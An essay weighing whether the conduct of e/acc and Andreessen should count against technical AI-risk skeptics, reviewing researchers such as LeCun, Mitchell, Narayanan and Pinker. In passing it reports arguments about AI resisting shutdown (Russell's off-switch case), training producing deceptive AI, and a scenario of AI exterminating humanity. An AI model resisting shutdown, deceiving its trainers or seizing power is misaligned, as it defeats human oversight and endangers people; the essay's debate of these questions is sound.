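Y Combinator's claim about jail was at least careless, because the people who wrote it could have checked the bill. They may have known they were exaggerating, but there is no good evidence either way. Many of the founders who signed probably trusted Y Combinator to have read the bill. If so, their signatures are evidence that they disliked the bill, but almost no evidence about whether it could send them to jail.

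I'd classify the remark about criminal liability "in some cases" as advocacy. People also sign their tax returns under penalty of perjury, and it would be true to say that they face criminal liability in some cases, but someone who heard only that might think people go to prison for arithmetic mistakes.

False claims are harder to trace once respected people pass them on. Lovely and his coauthor describe a letter in which several members of Congress objected that SB 1047 would make companies follow federal guidance that didn't exist yet. According to one of the bill's sponsors, the guidance did exist and the bill didn't require anyone to follow it. Nancy Pelosi cited the letter when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited both Pelosi and the members. Counting these as three separate objections would be the mistake Goldman warned about. This doesn't show that Pelosi or OpenAI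 lied, since they may have trusted the people they cited.

Casado later had second thoughts about his role. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) reports that he told a conference that December, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias". He said he should have a voice in debates about regulation but shouldn't drive them the way he had with SB 1047. He deserves some credit for saying this, though it would have been more useful before the veto. He still thought SB 1047 was the worst of the AI bills, because making developers liable would break with 30 to 40 years of policy. He hoped academics and technologists would inform lawmakers instead, but some of them had also signed the letter to Biden, including LeCun, a professor at New York University, and Carmack, a programmer.

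## Whether a movement's conduct counts against others who share its conclusion

Most of the AI researchers who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe did not sign the letter to President Biden or campaign against SB 1047. They haven't accused anyone of murder either, but they share a conclusion with people who have. The association argument treats this as a reason to distrust them:

1. E/acc's founders, Andreessen and their allies have often defended their claims badly.
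2. They think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
3. Technical skeptics think so too.
4. When people who reason badly hold a view, others who hold it have probably reasoned badly as well.
5. So readers should trust technical skeptics less.

Its rival holds that people answer only for their own conduct:

1. How far to trust a researcher depends on how she forms, defends, shares and corrects her own claims.
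2. Other people's conduct tells us nothing about how she does this.
3. E/acc's founders, Andreessen and their allies are other people.
4. So their conduct is no reason to trust her less.

Each argument has a premise that is too strong. If three accountants at a firm have falsified their books, an investor should look harder at the fourth, even if he did nothing wrong. So other people's conduct is sometimes evidence about a person, contrary to the rival argument's second premise. But the investor is suspicious because the four work together. He wouldn't suspect an accountant in another city who only shared their opinion of the tax code, and the association argument is closer to this case.

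### Fallacy and evidence

Textbooks treat guilt by association as a fallacy. Excelsior OWL's student guide, *Guilt by Association Fallacy*, defines it as connecting an opponent to a bad person or a demonized group to discredit the opponent's argument, and adds that the connection can be real.

Sometimes a real connection is also relevant. At the Tokyo Olympics, Russian athletes competed under the initials of their Olympic committee because of their country's doping scandal, and two American swimmers voiced suspicions about their rivals. An essay for the Prindle Institute replied that the Russians had been required to show that they weren't involved in doping. Someone who knows only a swimmer's nationality might reasonably be a little suspicious, but checks on the swimmer himself are much better evidence, and his nationality adds little after them. The essay concludes that association can't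 support a serious allegation "unless that association is evidentiary". Many technical skeptics have published under their own names for decades, so readers have plenty of evidence about them individually.

Guilt by association is a kind of ad hominem argument, which criticizes a speaker to discredit a claim. According to *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* (Aikin, 2025), a speaker's character matters most when the audience has only her word for a claim. But even if she gives an argument, the audience may have to trust that she hasn't left anything out. For example, if she says that some young people with book bags on a campus are probably students, it matters whether she also noticed that they were wearing visitor badges.

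So a skeptic's own character is relevant to people who rely on her word. The association argument also requires inferring her character from somebody else's.

A blog post, *Bad logic, but good statistics* (2011), defends ad hominem guesses as a starting point that people must then update with data. With no other information, for example, we should expect a doctor to know more about medicine than an accountant does. People seem able to reason this way. *Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) reports three experiments on arguments that reject an idea because Hitler favored it. Participants' judgments were sensitive to the probabilities that matter under Bayes' rule, so they weren't simply falling for a fallacy. But someone who updates sensibly can still reach a wrong conclusion if the probabilities he uses are wrong.

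### When bad company is evidence

The philosopher Joshua Blanchard makes a good case for taking such associations seriously. In *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company* (2020), he imagines someone who has read little about crime statistics, believes that refugees commit more crime than citizens, and then meets a white nationalist who agrees. The white nationalist may be wrong about refugees more often than he is right, or both may have picked up the belief in the same faulty way, perhaps from sensational news stories. Blanchard adds two moral worries, that the belief reflects a vice they share or has ugly implications the person hasn't noticed. He observes that people like to raise this kind of objection against their opponents but dismiss it when someone raises it against them.

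Blanchard thinks the problem is usually worse for laypeople than for experts, because experts have more evidence of their own. If someone who is very bad at arithmetic agrees that 35 plus 15 is 50, nobody needs to recalculate. Similarly, a researcher who has studied AI risk has less reason to worry about Andreessen's agreement than a reader whose opinion came from Twitter.

Levy (2020), in *When Is Company Unwelcome?*, offers a test. Bad company counts against a belief if their belief expresses the traits that make them bad company, or if one may have acquired the belief by the same unreliable route. In one of his examples, Seanan reads a magazine article and comes to believe that a certain drug treats Covid. She then learns that Donald Trump and his fervent supporters believe it too. That shouldn't bother her, because she didn't get the idea from Trump. Nnedi, who is new to the country,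 believes in the drug because Trump recommended it. When she finds out that most people who trust him on this do so because of values she rejects, she has learned something about her source. Seanan's belief could still be false. (The real drug behind the example was hydroxychloroquine, which most experts dismissed.)

By this test, someone who stopped worrying about AI after reading Andreessen's June essay should reconsider if she decides that he is careless, but a researcher who stopped worrying because of her own experiments has no such reason to. A shared bias is harder to rule out. Love of technology or hope of profit could make AI look safer than it is, so a researcher who shares these feelings with Andreessen might want to check her reasoning. But Melanie Mitchell, a longtime critic of AI hype, probably has different biases, if any.

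Piovarchy, in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, argues that even Levy and Blanchard worry too much. He distinguishes unreliable people, whose answers have little to do with the truth, from anti-reliable people, who are wrong more often than chance. Someone who knows nothing gets about half of a set of true-or-false questions right, so his answers aren't evidence either way. To be wrong nearly every time, he would have to track the truth in order to miss it, which is about as hard as being right. He could do this if he had access to someone reliable. Piovarchy imagines a university security guard who thinks scientists are conspirators and believes the opposite of whatever they say. Someone who reversed the guard's opinions would usually be right, but only because she would end up agreeing with the scientists.

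Andreessen's case shows why it is a mistake to treat a careless person as anti-reliable. He says AI won't kill us, so a reader who believed the opposite of whatever he says would become more worried. But he also expects an "intelligence takeoff", so the same reader would have to conclude that AI progress is about to stall, which ought to make her less worried. Piovarchy sums up his advice with the phrase "reversed stupidity is not intelligence", which he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about AI. The same advice is a reason not to distrust skeptics of AI risk because of e/acc.

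### A shared conclusion

Suppose a reader starts at 50 percent that the skeptical view is true, meaning that advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe. He then notices that the view has many loud and careless advocates. People who profit from AI have a reason to promote the view whether or not it is true, so he would have expected such advocates in either case. Say the probability of their appearing is 0.90 if the view is true and 0.95 if it is false, since a true view might attract better arguments that crowd out a few of the bad ones. Then:

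probability that the view is true = (0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

The reader's belief should fall by just over one percentage point. To push it down to a third, careless advocates would have to be twice as likely to appear if the view were false, which is hard to believe when the view has so much money behind it. Blanchard makes a similar point without numbers, arguing that we should expect some bad reasoners to hold any correct view. The absence of careless advocates would have been more informative. Its probability is 0.10 if the view is true and 0.05 if it is false, so the reader's belief would have risen to 67 percent.

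Aikin describes another way people infer that a view is bad from its bad advocates. They reason that their opponents would have given better arguments than insults if they had any. This works only if those opponents know the best case for their view and are trying to present it. Andreessen isn't an AI researcher, and his manifesto omits arguments he had already made. The advocates most people see are also unrepresentative, because catchy claims spread faster than careful ones. The inference would be much stronger if the leading skeptics among researchers had plenty of time and space to make their case and still produced only insults.

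If a view became less credible whenever foolish people defended it, its opponents could discredit it by paying foolish people to do so. Piovarchy opens his paper with a similar idea from the science-fiction writer H. Beam Piper, that anyone can discredit a true story by placing ten obviously false ones beside it. This would be easy on a site where many advocates use pseudonyms.

Readers also reason less well when someone has insulted them or their friends. Aikin cites an experiment by Ashley Anderson and colleagues in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology, and some also saw hostile comments attached to it. Among people who already had an opinion, those who saw the comments became more extreme in their views. Someone who finds e/acc obnoxious may feel surer that AI is dangerous without having learned anything about AI.

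### What counts as associating with someone

Anderson's warning sign of "voluntarily associating with crackpots" concerns things a scientist chooses to do, such as publishing crackpots' work, and a scientist doesn't choose who agrees with her.

She also doesn't always choose whose lists she appears on. Anderson discusses a report in which the minority staff of a US Senate committee claimed to name more than 700 scientists who rejected global warming. Many of those named accepted it and protested in vain about being included. Andreessen's patron saints, such as Ada Lovelace, who died in 1852, had even less say.

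Strictly applied, the sign doesn't cover e/acc, because it is limited to publicly notorious theories. The argument from thermodynamics to acceleration is weak, but most people have never heard of it. The belief that AI won't kill us isn't a crackpot theory either, since many good researchers hold it.

But Anderson's reason for including the sign applies more widely. A scientist who publishes or signs something with other people vouches for them to some extent, and readers can ask whether she did so carefully. The same applies if she lets them use her name in an advertisement or on a board of advisers. Debating them is different, because nobody assumes that debaters endorse each other.

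### Shared funding

If a16z invests in a researcher's company, she has a conflict of interest, which is a reason to rely less on what she says about AI regulation. The money could bias her judgment just as much if a16z had never said anything false. So a reader who has already taken the investment into account shouldn't trust her even less because the firm misled the House of Lords. He should ask how much money is involved, whether she disclosed it, and whether she held the same opinion before she received it.

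Money can also mislead the public without corrupting anybody. Suppose 100 researchers are evenly divided about whether AI threatens humanity. Reporters normally quote one in ten of them, five on each side. An investor then pays for press officers, conferences and travel for 20 more of the skeptics. The public now hears from 25 skeptics and five worried researchers, though no researcher has changed their mind. Readers who count voices will think the skeptics outnumber their opponents five to one. They would be wrong to distrust any of the 25 because of this, but they should look for a survey instead of counting voices.

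### Joint statements

A signature tells us something about the person who gave it. Suppose a reader thinks a certain researcher is 80 percent likely to be careful about her public claims. Careful people sign a statement they haven't checked with probability 0.1, and careless people with probability 0.4. Then she signs one:

careful and signs: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

careless and signs: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

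The two are equal, so the reader should now think she is 50 percent likely to be careful. That is a large drop for one signature, but its size depends on the statement. If the unchecked claim is a single sentence in a long letter whose main request she supports, careful people might sign with probability 0.3, and the reader's estimate falls only to 75 percent. If it is the letter's main claim and concerns her own specialty, careful people might sign with probability 0.02, and the estimate falls to 17 percent. The letter to Biden had features of both cases, since its claim about black boxes was incidental to its request but within the expertise of some signatories.

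Whether she publicly corrects the claim is also evidence of how careful she is. Suppose careful people publicly correct a claim they signed half the time when they learn it was false, and careless people do so one time in ten. A reader who thought there was a 50 percent chance that she was careful would raise it to 83 percent if she corrected the claim and lower it to 36 percent if she didn't.

When a signature makes a researcher look careless, her opinion becomes weaker evidence for her view, but it doesn't become evidence against it. Suppose a careful researcher would endorse the skeptical view with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, while a careless one would endorse it with probability 0.5 in either case. A reader who gives the view a 50 percent chance and thinks she is 80 percent likely to be careful should move to about 63 percent when she endorses it. If her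 signature has lowered that 80 percent to 50, he should move to about 58 percent instead.

### Silence about allies' errors

A technical skeptic who never signed anything may still have heard e/acc supporters say false things and kept quiet. Her silence is evidence against her only if a careful person would probably have spoken up.

Even a careful researcher usually wouldn't have corrected the false claim publicly, because people make thousands of false claims about AI every day and researchers have other things to do. Suppose a careful researcher would publicly correct a given error 5 percent of the time and a careless one 1 percent of the time. If a reader thinks a particular researcher is 80 percent likely to be careful, her silence lowers that estimate only to about 79 percent. But if an interviewer reads her the claim and asks whether it is true, a careful researcher might correct it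 80 percent of the time and a careless one 30 percent of the time. Dodging the question would then lower the estimate from 80 percent to about 53 percent.

People often take silence for agreement, and Aikin explains how insults exploit this. An aggressive speaker makes objecting unpleasant, so fewer people object and his claim looks uncontroversial. His insults also show his allies how he would treat them if they disagreed with him publicly. A researcher who thinks fears about AI are overblown, but also thinks e/acc's arguments are poor, may stay silent to avoid being called a decel. We can then infer little about how she reasons, because her silence comes from caution or timidity.

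Silence is more revealing when it is selective. Someone who regularly corrects exaggerations by people who fear AI clearly has the time and knowledge to do so and isn't afraid of an argument. If she has seen equally bad claims from her own side and never corrects them, lack of time doesn't explain it. Her corrections may all be accurate, and readers can still learn from them, but they shouldn't rely on her for a fair picture of the whole debate.

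### Do scholars owe public disavowals?

Researchers can often recognize at a glance a false technical claim that a legislator might need weeks to identify. Movements also rely on researchers' reputations, as when a firm tells a government that the science is on its side, though the researchers themselves may know better. This is a good reason for experts to speak up more than they do.

It doesn't support a general duty for researchers to disavow the errors of everyone who agrees with them. Such a duty would have no clear limit, and it would fall hardest on researchers whose opinions happened to attract noisy supporters, in effect penalizing them for their conclusions. The people demanding a disavowal are often opponents who want an embarrassing quotation. Disavowals can also backfire. Anderson reports research showing that people remember a claim they have heard repeatedly but forget that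 someone debunked it.

A narrower duty is more reasonable. A scholar should correct a false claim if she signed it, if others cite her work or use her name to support it, or if she has a position with the group spreading it. In each case people believe the claim partly because of her. The correction should go to whoever received the claim. The scientists who asked the Senate staff to take them off the list did enough, even though the staff ignored them.

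### When noise looks like agreement

E/acc can make technical skeptics look worse than they are, but it can also make them look better by giving the impression that many people have independently concluded that AI is safe.

Suppose a reader hears 30 people say so, and treats each as weak evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.2. If he starts at even odds, he ends up nearly certain, at about 237 to 1. But if 27 of them, like the followers of Goldman's guru, only repeat what the other three concluded, he should end up at about 1.7 to 1, or 63 percent. The three researchers haven't done anything wrong, and their opinions are as much evidence as they were before the others repeated them.

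News coverage can create the same impression. Anderson cites a study of two leading American newspapers in which nearly 60 percent of articles on climate change suggested uncertainty about whether it was happening or what caused it, compared with 9 percent in New Zealand and Finland. Reporters had tried to be balanced by quoting people on both sides, even when some of them knew little about the subject. AI researchers really are divided about catastrophe, so reporters should quote skeptics. But readers learn very little about what computer scientists think from an article that sets a worried computer scientist against an unworried investor.

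### The reverse test

Critics of people who fear AI also use association arguments. Anyone who thinks e/acc's conduct discredits technical skeptics should accept the same inference against people who fear AI, if the evidence is equally good.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping philosophies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their 2024 paper, they argue that the thinking behind much of the effort to build AGI is rooted in 20th-century eugenics. They say that discriminatory attitudes such as racism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

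This is more than guilt by association. According to *Time*, they also think these philosophies influence what their followers are willing to tolerate, which is a causal claim that people can investigate. But that claim doesn't bear much on whether AI is dangerous. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, explains how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. By Levy's test, the history of eugenics would count against the fear of AI if that fear expressed eugenic attitudes, and it is hard to see how it does. Someone could think that a machine might escape its makers' control whatever their views on human heredity. Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build an all-knowing system and work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

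Critics apply the TESCREAL label both to people who want to accelerate AI and to people who fear it. Distrusting everyone under the label therefore gives a reader no reason to prefer one group's view of the risk to the other's.

In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) criticizes risk proponents more directly. He argues that to weigh Jacob Coxon's warning, people need to understand the rationalist community, a Berkeley-centered subculture that produces many of the loudest warnings about AI. He describes nearly 500 people at a winter ceremony about the possible end of humanity, workshops that former participants call coercive, and a splinter sect whose members have been linked to six deaths. He also says friendships, funding and sexual relationships connect the organizations now asking for the public's trust.

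Many readers thought this was one long ad hominem. Duncan answered them the following month by separating the claim that members of this community are the right people to keep AI safe from the claim that AI is very likely to kill everyone. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) says that looking into the record of someone who asks for a position of trust is "a reference check", and that he is happy to argue about extinction on the merits.

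That distinction is right, and it applies equally to e/acc. If Andreessen or Verdon asks to advise a government on AI, their record of stating facts and disclosing interests is relevant, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will kill anyone. Advisers should also be judged on their own conduct. Duncan mentions that the community's main training organization admitted it had lent legitimacy to a man facing credible allegations of abuse and hadn't responded adequately. It is fair to question the people who ran the organization about this, but it isn't a reason to distrust a professor in Montreal who has never been to one of its workshops.

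Duncan also uses arithmetic to argue that independent oversight is impossible in such a small world. Someone who changes jobs every few years might have 600 close colleagues in a decade, and if each of them has 600 more, that makes 360,000, about the size of the Bay Area's engineering workforce. He admits that this ignores how much those circles overlap. By the same reasoning, even a skeptic at a Bay Area startup would not be independent of Andreessen, because only two links would separate them. His better point is that an evaluator shouldn't check the work of someone she is dating, a specific conflict of interest that people can disclose.

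Duncan compares extinction by AI to a planet-killing asteroid, which he thinks deserves somebody's attention but shouldn't dominate policy. He objects that there is no base rate behind estimates such as the one by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance at more than one in ten within a decade. But astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits, and Duncan has nothing like that for AI, so his own estimate that the risk is tiny also lacks a base rate.

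The newsletter writer SE Gyges goes much further in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026), claiming that everyone in AI safety outside a core group around Yudkowsky is "in effect, a smokescreen" for that group. On this theory, researchers with no connection to Berkeley don't count as independent support, because they only help to hide the core. The same reasoning would make every technical skeptic a smokescreen for a16z, and no skeptic could show otherwise.

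The four links give the same advice on both sides:

| Link | Technical skeptic | Risk proponent | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared conclusion | Agrees with Andreessen that AI won't kill us | Agrees with Yudkowsky that it might | Change almost nothing |
| Shared funding | Owns a company in which a16z has invested | Has a grant from a donor who fears AI | Rely less on unsupported opinions, and check the arguments as usual |
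| Joint statement | Signs a letter that includes a false claim | Signs a letter that includes a false claim | Trust the signer less, depending on how central the claim was and whether she corrected it |
| Silence | Corrects only people who fear AI | Corrects only people who don't | Look elsewhere for the errors she leaves out |

A reader who applies the weak inference from a shared conclusion to both sides ends up where he started. Fear attracts attention whether or not it is justified, so suppose the probability that some people carelessly predict disaster is 0.95 if the danger is imaginary and 0.90 if it is real. Hearing from them then raises his confidence in the skeptical view from 49 percent back to 50.

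The rule can still produce different results for the two sides if the facts differ. Rationalists in Berkeley have often read the same essays and worked for each other's organizations, so 20 of them agreeing about AI counts for much less than 20 independent opinions. Geoffrey Hinton's agreement with them counts for more, because he spent his career in academic research and at Google and came to share their worry late. Technical skeptics are more scattered, so their agreement may be more independent. But some skeptics sell AI, which gives them a financial reason to say it is safe.

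## The technical skeptics, judged one by one

Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued on the same side in the Toronto debate of June 2023, but of the two, only LeCun later signed the letter to President Biden. Because skeptics who share a conclusion can differ in this way, it helps to ask whether each one gives reasons that others can check, answers published objections, corrects errors, and has any link to e/acc, Andreessen or his firm besides agreeing with them.

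None of the researchers discussed here seems to have published a detailed response to e/acc or the manifesto. This is unsurprising, since few scientists review essays by investors, but readers have to compare each researcher's views with the movement's on their own.

### Where separate judgment is plainly right

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adapt slowly to new tools. They think people can control it through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", from November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They still expect people and institutions to determine how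 quickly its effects occur.

Other people can check much of what Kapoor and Narayanan claim. Surveys measure how quickly businesses adopt AI, and tests will show whether the "growing chasm" they see between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks persists. They are also known for finding errors in other people's work. In 2023 they showed that "leakage", in which information from the test data slips into a model's training and makes it look more accurate than it is, had affected published research in 17 fields.

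Narayanan and Kapoor also answer their critics. In the summer of 2025, Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to become superhuman soon, wrote a critique of "AI as Normal Technology". That September, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their view that addressed common misunderstandings. In November they wrote an essay with several of the group's members about what the two sides agreed on. This exchange is a very good example of what Anderson wants from experts.

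Like a16z, Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of restricting open models. But in a 2024 paper with Bommasani and many others, they asked how much danger such models add beyond what people could already do without them, and found that most existing studies hadn't measured this. Anyone can apply that test to a particular model and reach the opposite conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with much of the manifesto. Andreessen expects an intelligence takeoff and lists risk management among his enemies, while they don't assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

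Mitchell thinks AI systems lack much of the understanding people bring to a task, and that observers often mistake good performance for understanding. She also doubts that a machine could be smart enough to outwit humanity but fail to understand what people want from it.

Her experiments are a good example of self-correction. In 2023 she and two colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles in which colored grids change according to a hidden rule. GPT-4 did far worse than people, but the researchers had given it only brief instructions, which may have made the comparison unfair. Later that year Mitchell and other colleagues repeated the test with fuller instructions and a worked example. GPT-4 improved but remained well behind. In 2025 her group reported a result that weakened her earlier contrast between people and machines. The best newer models matched people's accuracy when the puzzles were in text form,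 though they often relied on shortcuts that the puzzles' designers hadn't intended.

Mitchell's experiments test what AI can do and provide less evidence about what it will aim at. She doubts that a highly intelligent machine would be obtuse about what people want. The usual reply is that it could understand what they want and still pursue something else. She has at least faced people who make that reply, including Yoshua Bengio in Toronto. Her only link to Andreessen is that she also doubts AI will wipe us out. She debated beside LeCun, but that doesn't make her responsible for a letter he signed five months later.

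Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the open-source group EleutherAI, and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, published "AI is easy to control" in November 2023. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1 percent. They argue mainly that developers can read and adjust every number inside a model and rerun its training as often as they like. Parents and governments, they note, mostly succeed in influencing people without such access.

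Belrose and Pope call AI systems "white boxes", which sounds like the mistaken claim a16z had made to President Biden that same month. But they mean only that developers have access to the numbers inside these systems and use it in training. They don't claim that anyone understands what all the numbers do.

In their best-known later essay, they argue against the claim that training will probably produce a deceptive AI because many more possible goals would lead an AI to deceive its trainers than to be honest with them. They point out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should fail on new data, since most functions that fit a network's training examples do badly on anything else, yet trained networks often do well. They posted the essay on LessWrong, where many readers disagree with them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that they were counting the wrong things and that a better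 version of the argument withstands their objection. Belrose argued with him and others in the comments. Pope had earlier written a long reply to an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, addressing his claims one by one.

So they give reasons and answer objections, and they do it where their opponents are most likely to see it. Their record on correcting errors is harder to judge because the essay's central claim is a forecast. They published it on a website called AI Optimism, choosing their own label over e/acc's. AI has changed a great deal since 2023, so it's worth checking whether they still hold their 1 percent estimate before relying on it.

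### Where their own acts complicate it

Andrew Ng joked in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) lists him among researchers who think the future is too uncertain for such worries to be useful now. It also quotes the standard answer, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that nobody is trying to put billions of people on Mars, but companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. Russell thought a better comparison was moving the human race to Mars with no plan for what to breathe.

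Besides repeating the joke, Ng looked into the risk himself. In June 2023 he recorded a conversation with Geoffrey Hinton, and they agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks. He asked other worried people how AI might cause extinction, and complained that their answers were vague and amounted to saying that it could happen. That December he described trying to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave it a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, asked it to cut carbon emissions, and told it that humans were the main cause of them. GPT-4 never used the function and instead suggested measures such as a publicity campaign. Other people could repeat the test, which counts in its favor, but it shows only how one model behaved in a simple set-up.

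Ng was less careful about motives. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Hinton answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. As Yandle's theory suggests, a company can exploit a sincere fear, so Ng may have been right about some lobbyists. But his charge doesn't explain why people like Hinton are afraid.

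Ng, who campaigned against SB 1047, also runs a fund that builds AI start-ups and joined Amazon's board in 2024. These interests are public and aren't ties to a16z, but they are a reason to judge his claims about regulation by the arguments he gives rather than take his word for them.

LeCun is the hardest skeptic to judge. He thinks today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, because they don't learn how the physical world works and can't plan well. He expects researchers to build machines that can do both, and to make them safe by giving them objectives that include guardrails, much as engineers made jet engines safe by improving the design. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a post in which LeCun put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent.

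LeCun gives his reasons at length. In 2022 he described the kind of machine he has in mind in a paper of about 60 pages, which he posted on a site where anyone can comment. In 2019 he argued on Facebook with Russell, Bengio and others about whether a machine would resist being switched off. Russell argued that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent that. LeCun replied that people clever enough to build such a machine would hardly be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. His answer assumes that the designers would know how to write them. In 2023 the safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised this objection against the 2022 paper in detail, and LeCun doesn't seem to have responded.

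His record on correction is weaker. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Models learned it soon afterwards. Making a wrong forecast isn't a serious fault, and he could still be right that language models lack something important. But he has kept making confident forecasts about what these models can't do, and he doesn't seem to have explained publicly what he got wrong in that one.

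LeCun also questions his opponents' motives. In the autumn of 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture their regulators, and said that Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. At the time he worked for Meta, whose board includes Andreessen. Meta was giving its models away and would have suffered from the rules LeCun opposed.

LeCun also signed the letter to Biden, which made a false claim about his own specialty that he hasn't publicly corrected. People who rely on his word should therefore check his public statements about policy more carefully than they would check Mitchell's. This follows from what LeCun himself signed, and would be true even if Andreessen had never written a manifesto. The letter doesn't count against the 2022 paper, because readers can assess the design in it without trusting LeCun.

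### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, has dismissed AI doomsday scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He knows a great deal about human intelligence but doesn't work on machine learning, which puts him around the middle of Anderson's ladder. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, ranks no higher. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted Pinker as saying that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly from them, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

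On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He accused Pinker of making or repeating claims that people who fear AI do so only because they are male, are untrustworthy because of their "unconventional lifestyles", and are paranoid and deserve to be laughed out of the room.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined six days later. He called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complicated issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He had taken part in only one, in which he and the science writer Matt Ridley beat Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton, and he didn't find it edifying. This is a good reason to refuse, since Goldman had also warned that a skilled debater can look like an expert. (Ridley is one of Andreessen's patron saints, which shows how easily a determined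 critic could find a link between Pinker and the manifesto that means nothing.)

Pinker apologized for any inadvertent offense. He said he admired Alexander and had never publicly disagreed with him or called him names. He still thinks most doomsday scenarios are "preposterous", but says that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

His defense is only partly successful. "Preposterous" is a fair word for a scenario. But Alexander had complained partly about Pinker spreading other people's attacks, which Pinker could do without calling anyone names himself. Pinker's 2023 remarks also went beyond ideas. He said that the people who fear AI share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. A critic can check their arguments for the habit, but bringing up membership is guilt by association.

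Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander 2026). He agrees that live debates are bad for finding the truth and admits he wasn't proposing one for that purpose. He writes, "I think your public writing on this topic has been dishonorable", and says it would be satisfying to read Pinker's own words to him on a stage and watch him squirm. He also apologizes for the podcasters who pestered Pinker about hosting the event. Alexander is candid about his motive, but wanting to humiliate someone is a poor reason to debate them.

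Pinker's four arguments were better than the insults. Alexander went through them in order and began by quoting the first in full. In it, Pinker says that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

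Alexander answers that he needs only a much weaker claim, which is that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will pass us. He adds that abilities tend to rise together, both across animal species and across generations of AI, so a model that is better at translation is usually also better at writing sonnets and forecasting elections. This is a good answer to the complaint that intelligence isn't one thing. It is a weaker answer to Pinker's point about experiments, since even a very intelligent chemist has to wait for a reaction to finish. Pinker would have a stronger case if he pressed the question of how much this waiting would slow down a machine.

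Alexander also reviews Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 both men joined a group discussion on whether larger language models would stop making GPT-3's blunders, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker was among those more impressed by the blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by the abilities. (Pinker's claim that he never publicly disagreed with Alexander is technically defensible but a little generous to himself, because his published dispute that year was with Aaronson.) According to Alexander, Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't fix such problems, and in 2023 doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 could add trophies, and by the autumn of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids.

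By Goldman's standard, this track record is a reason to trust Pinker less about what AI will be able to do. It has little bearing on his other doubt, whether a more intelligent machine would want power.

Pinker published his long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in Quillette on 23 November (Pinker, 2026). The title of its first section, "Really? Really?", comes from the question Alexander had wanted to ask him on stage. Pinker begins by quoting the grimmer of the two endings of "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander helped write. In that ending, an AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

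Pinker quotes his opponent's own text, which is good practice, but then blurs the dates. He says that Alexander hasn't given any dates for extinction, but adds that 2027, "about six weeks from now", was the authors' most likely year. That was their most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, and the killing in the passage he quotes takes place in mid-2030. To his credit, he also says that their median dates were later, but a reader could still come away thinking that the authors expected everyone to be dead in a few weeks.

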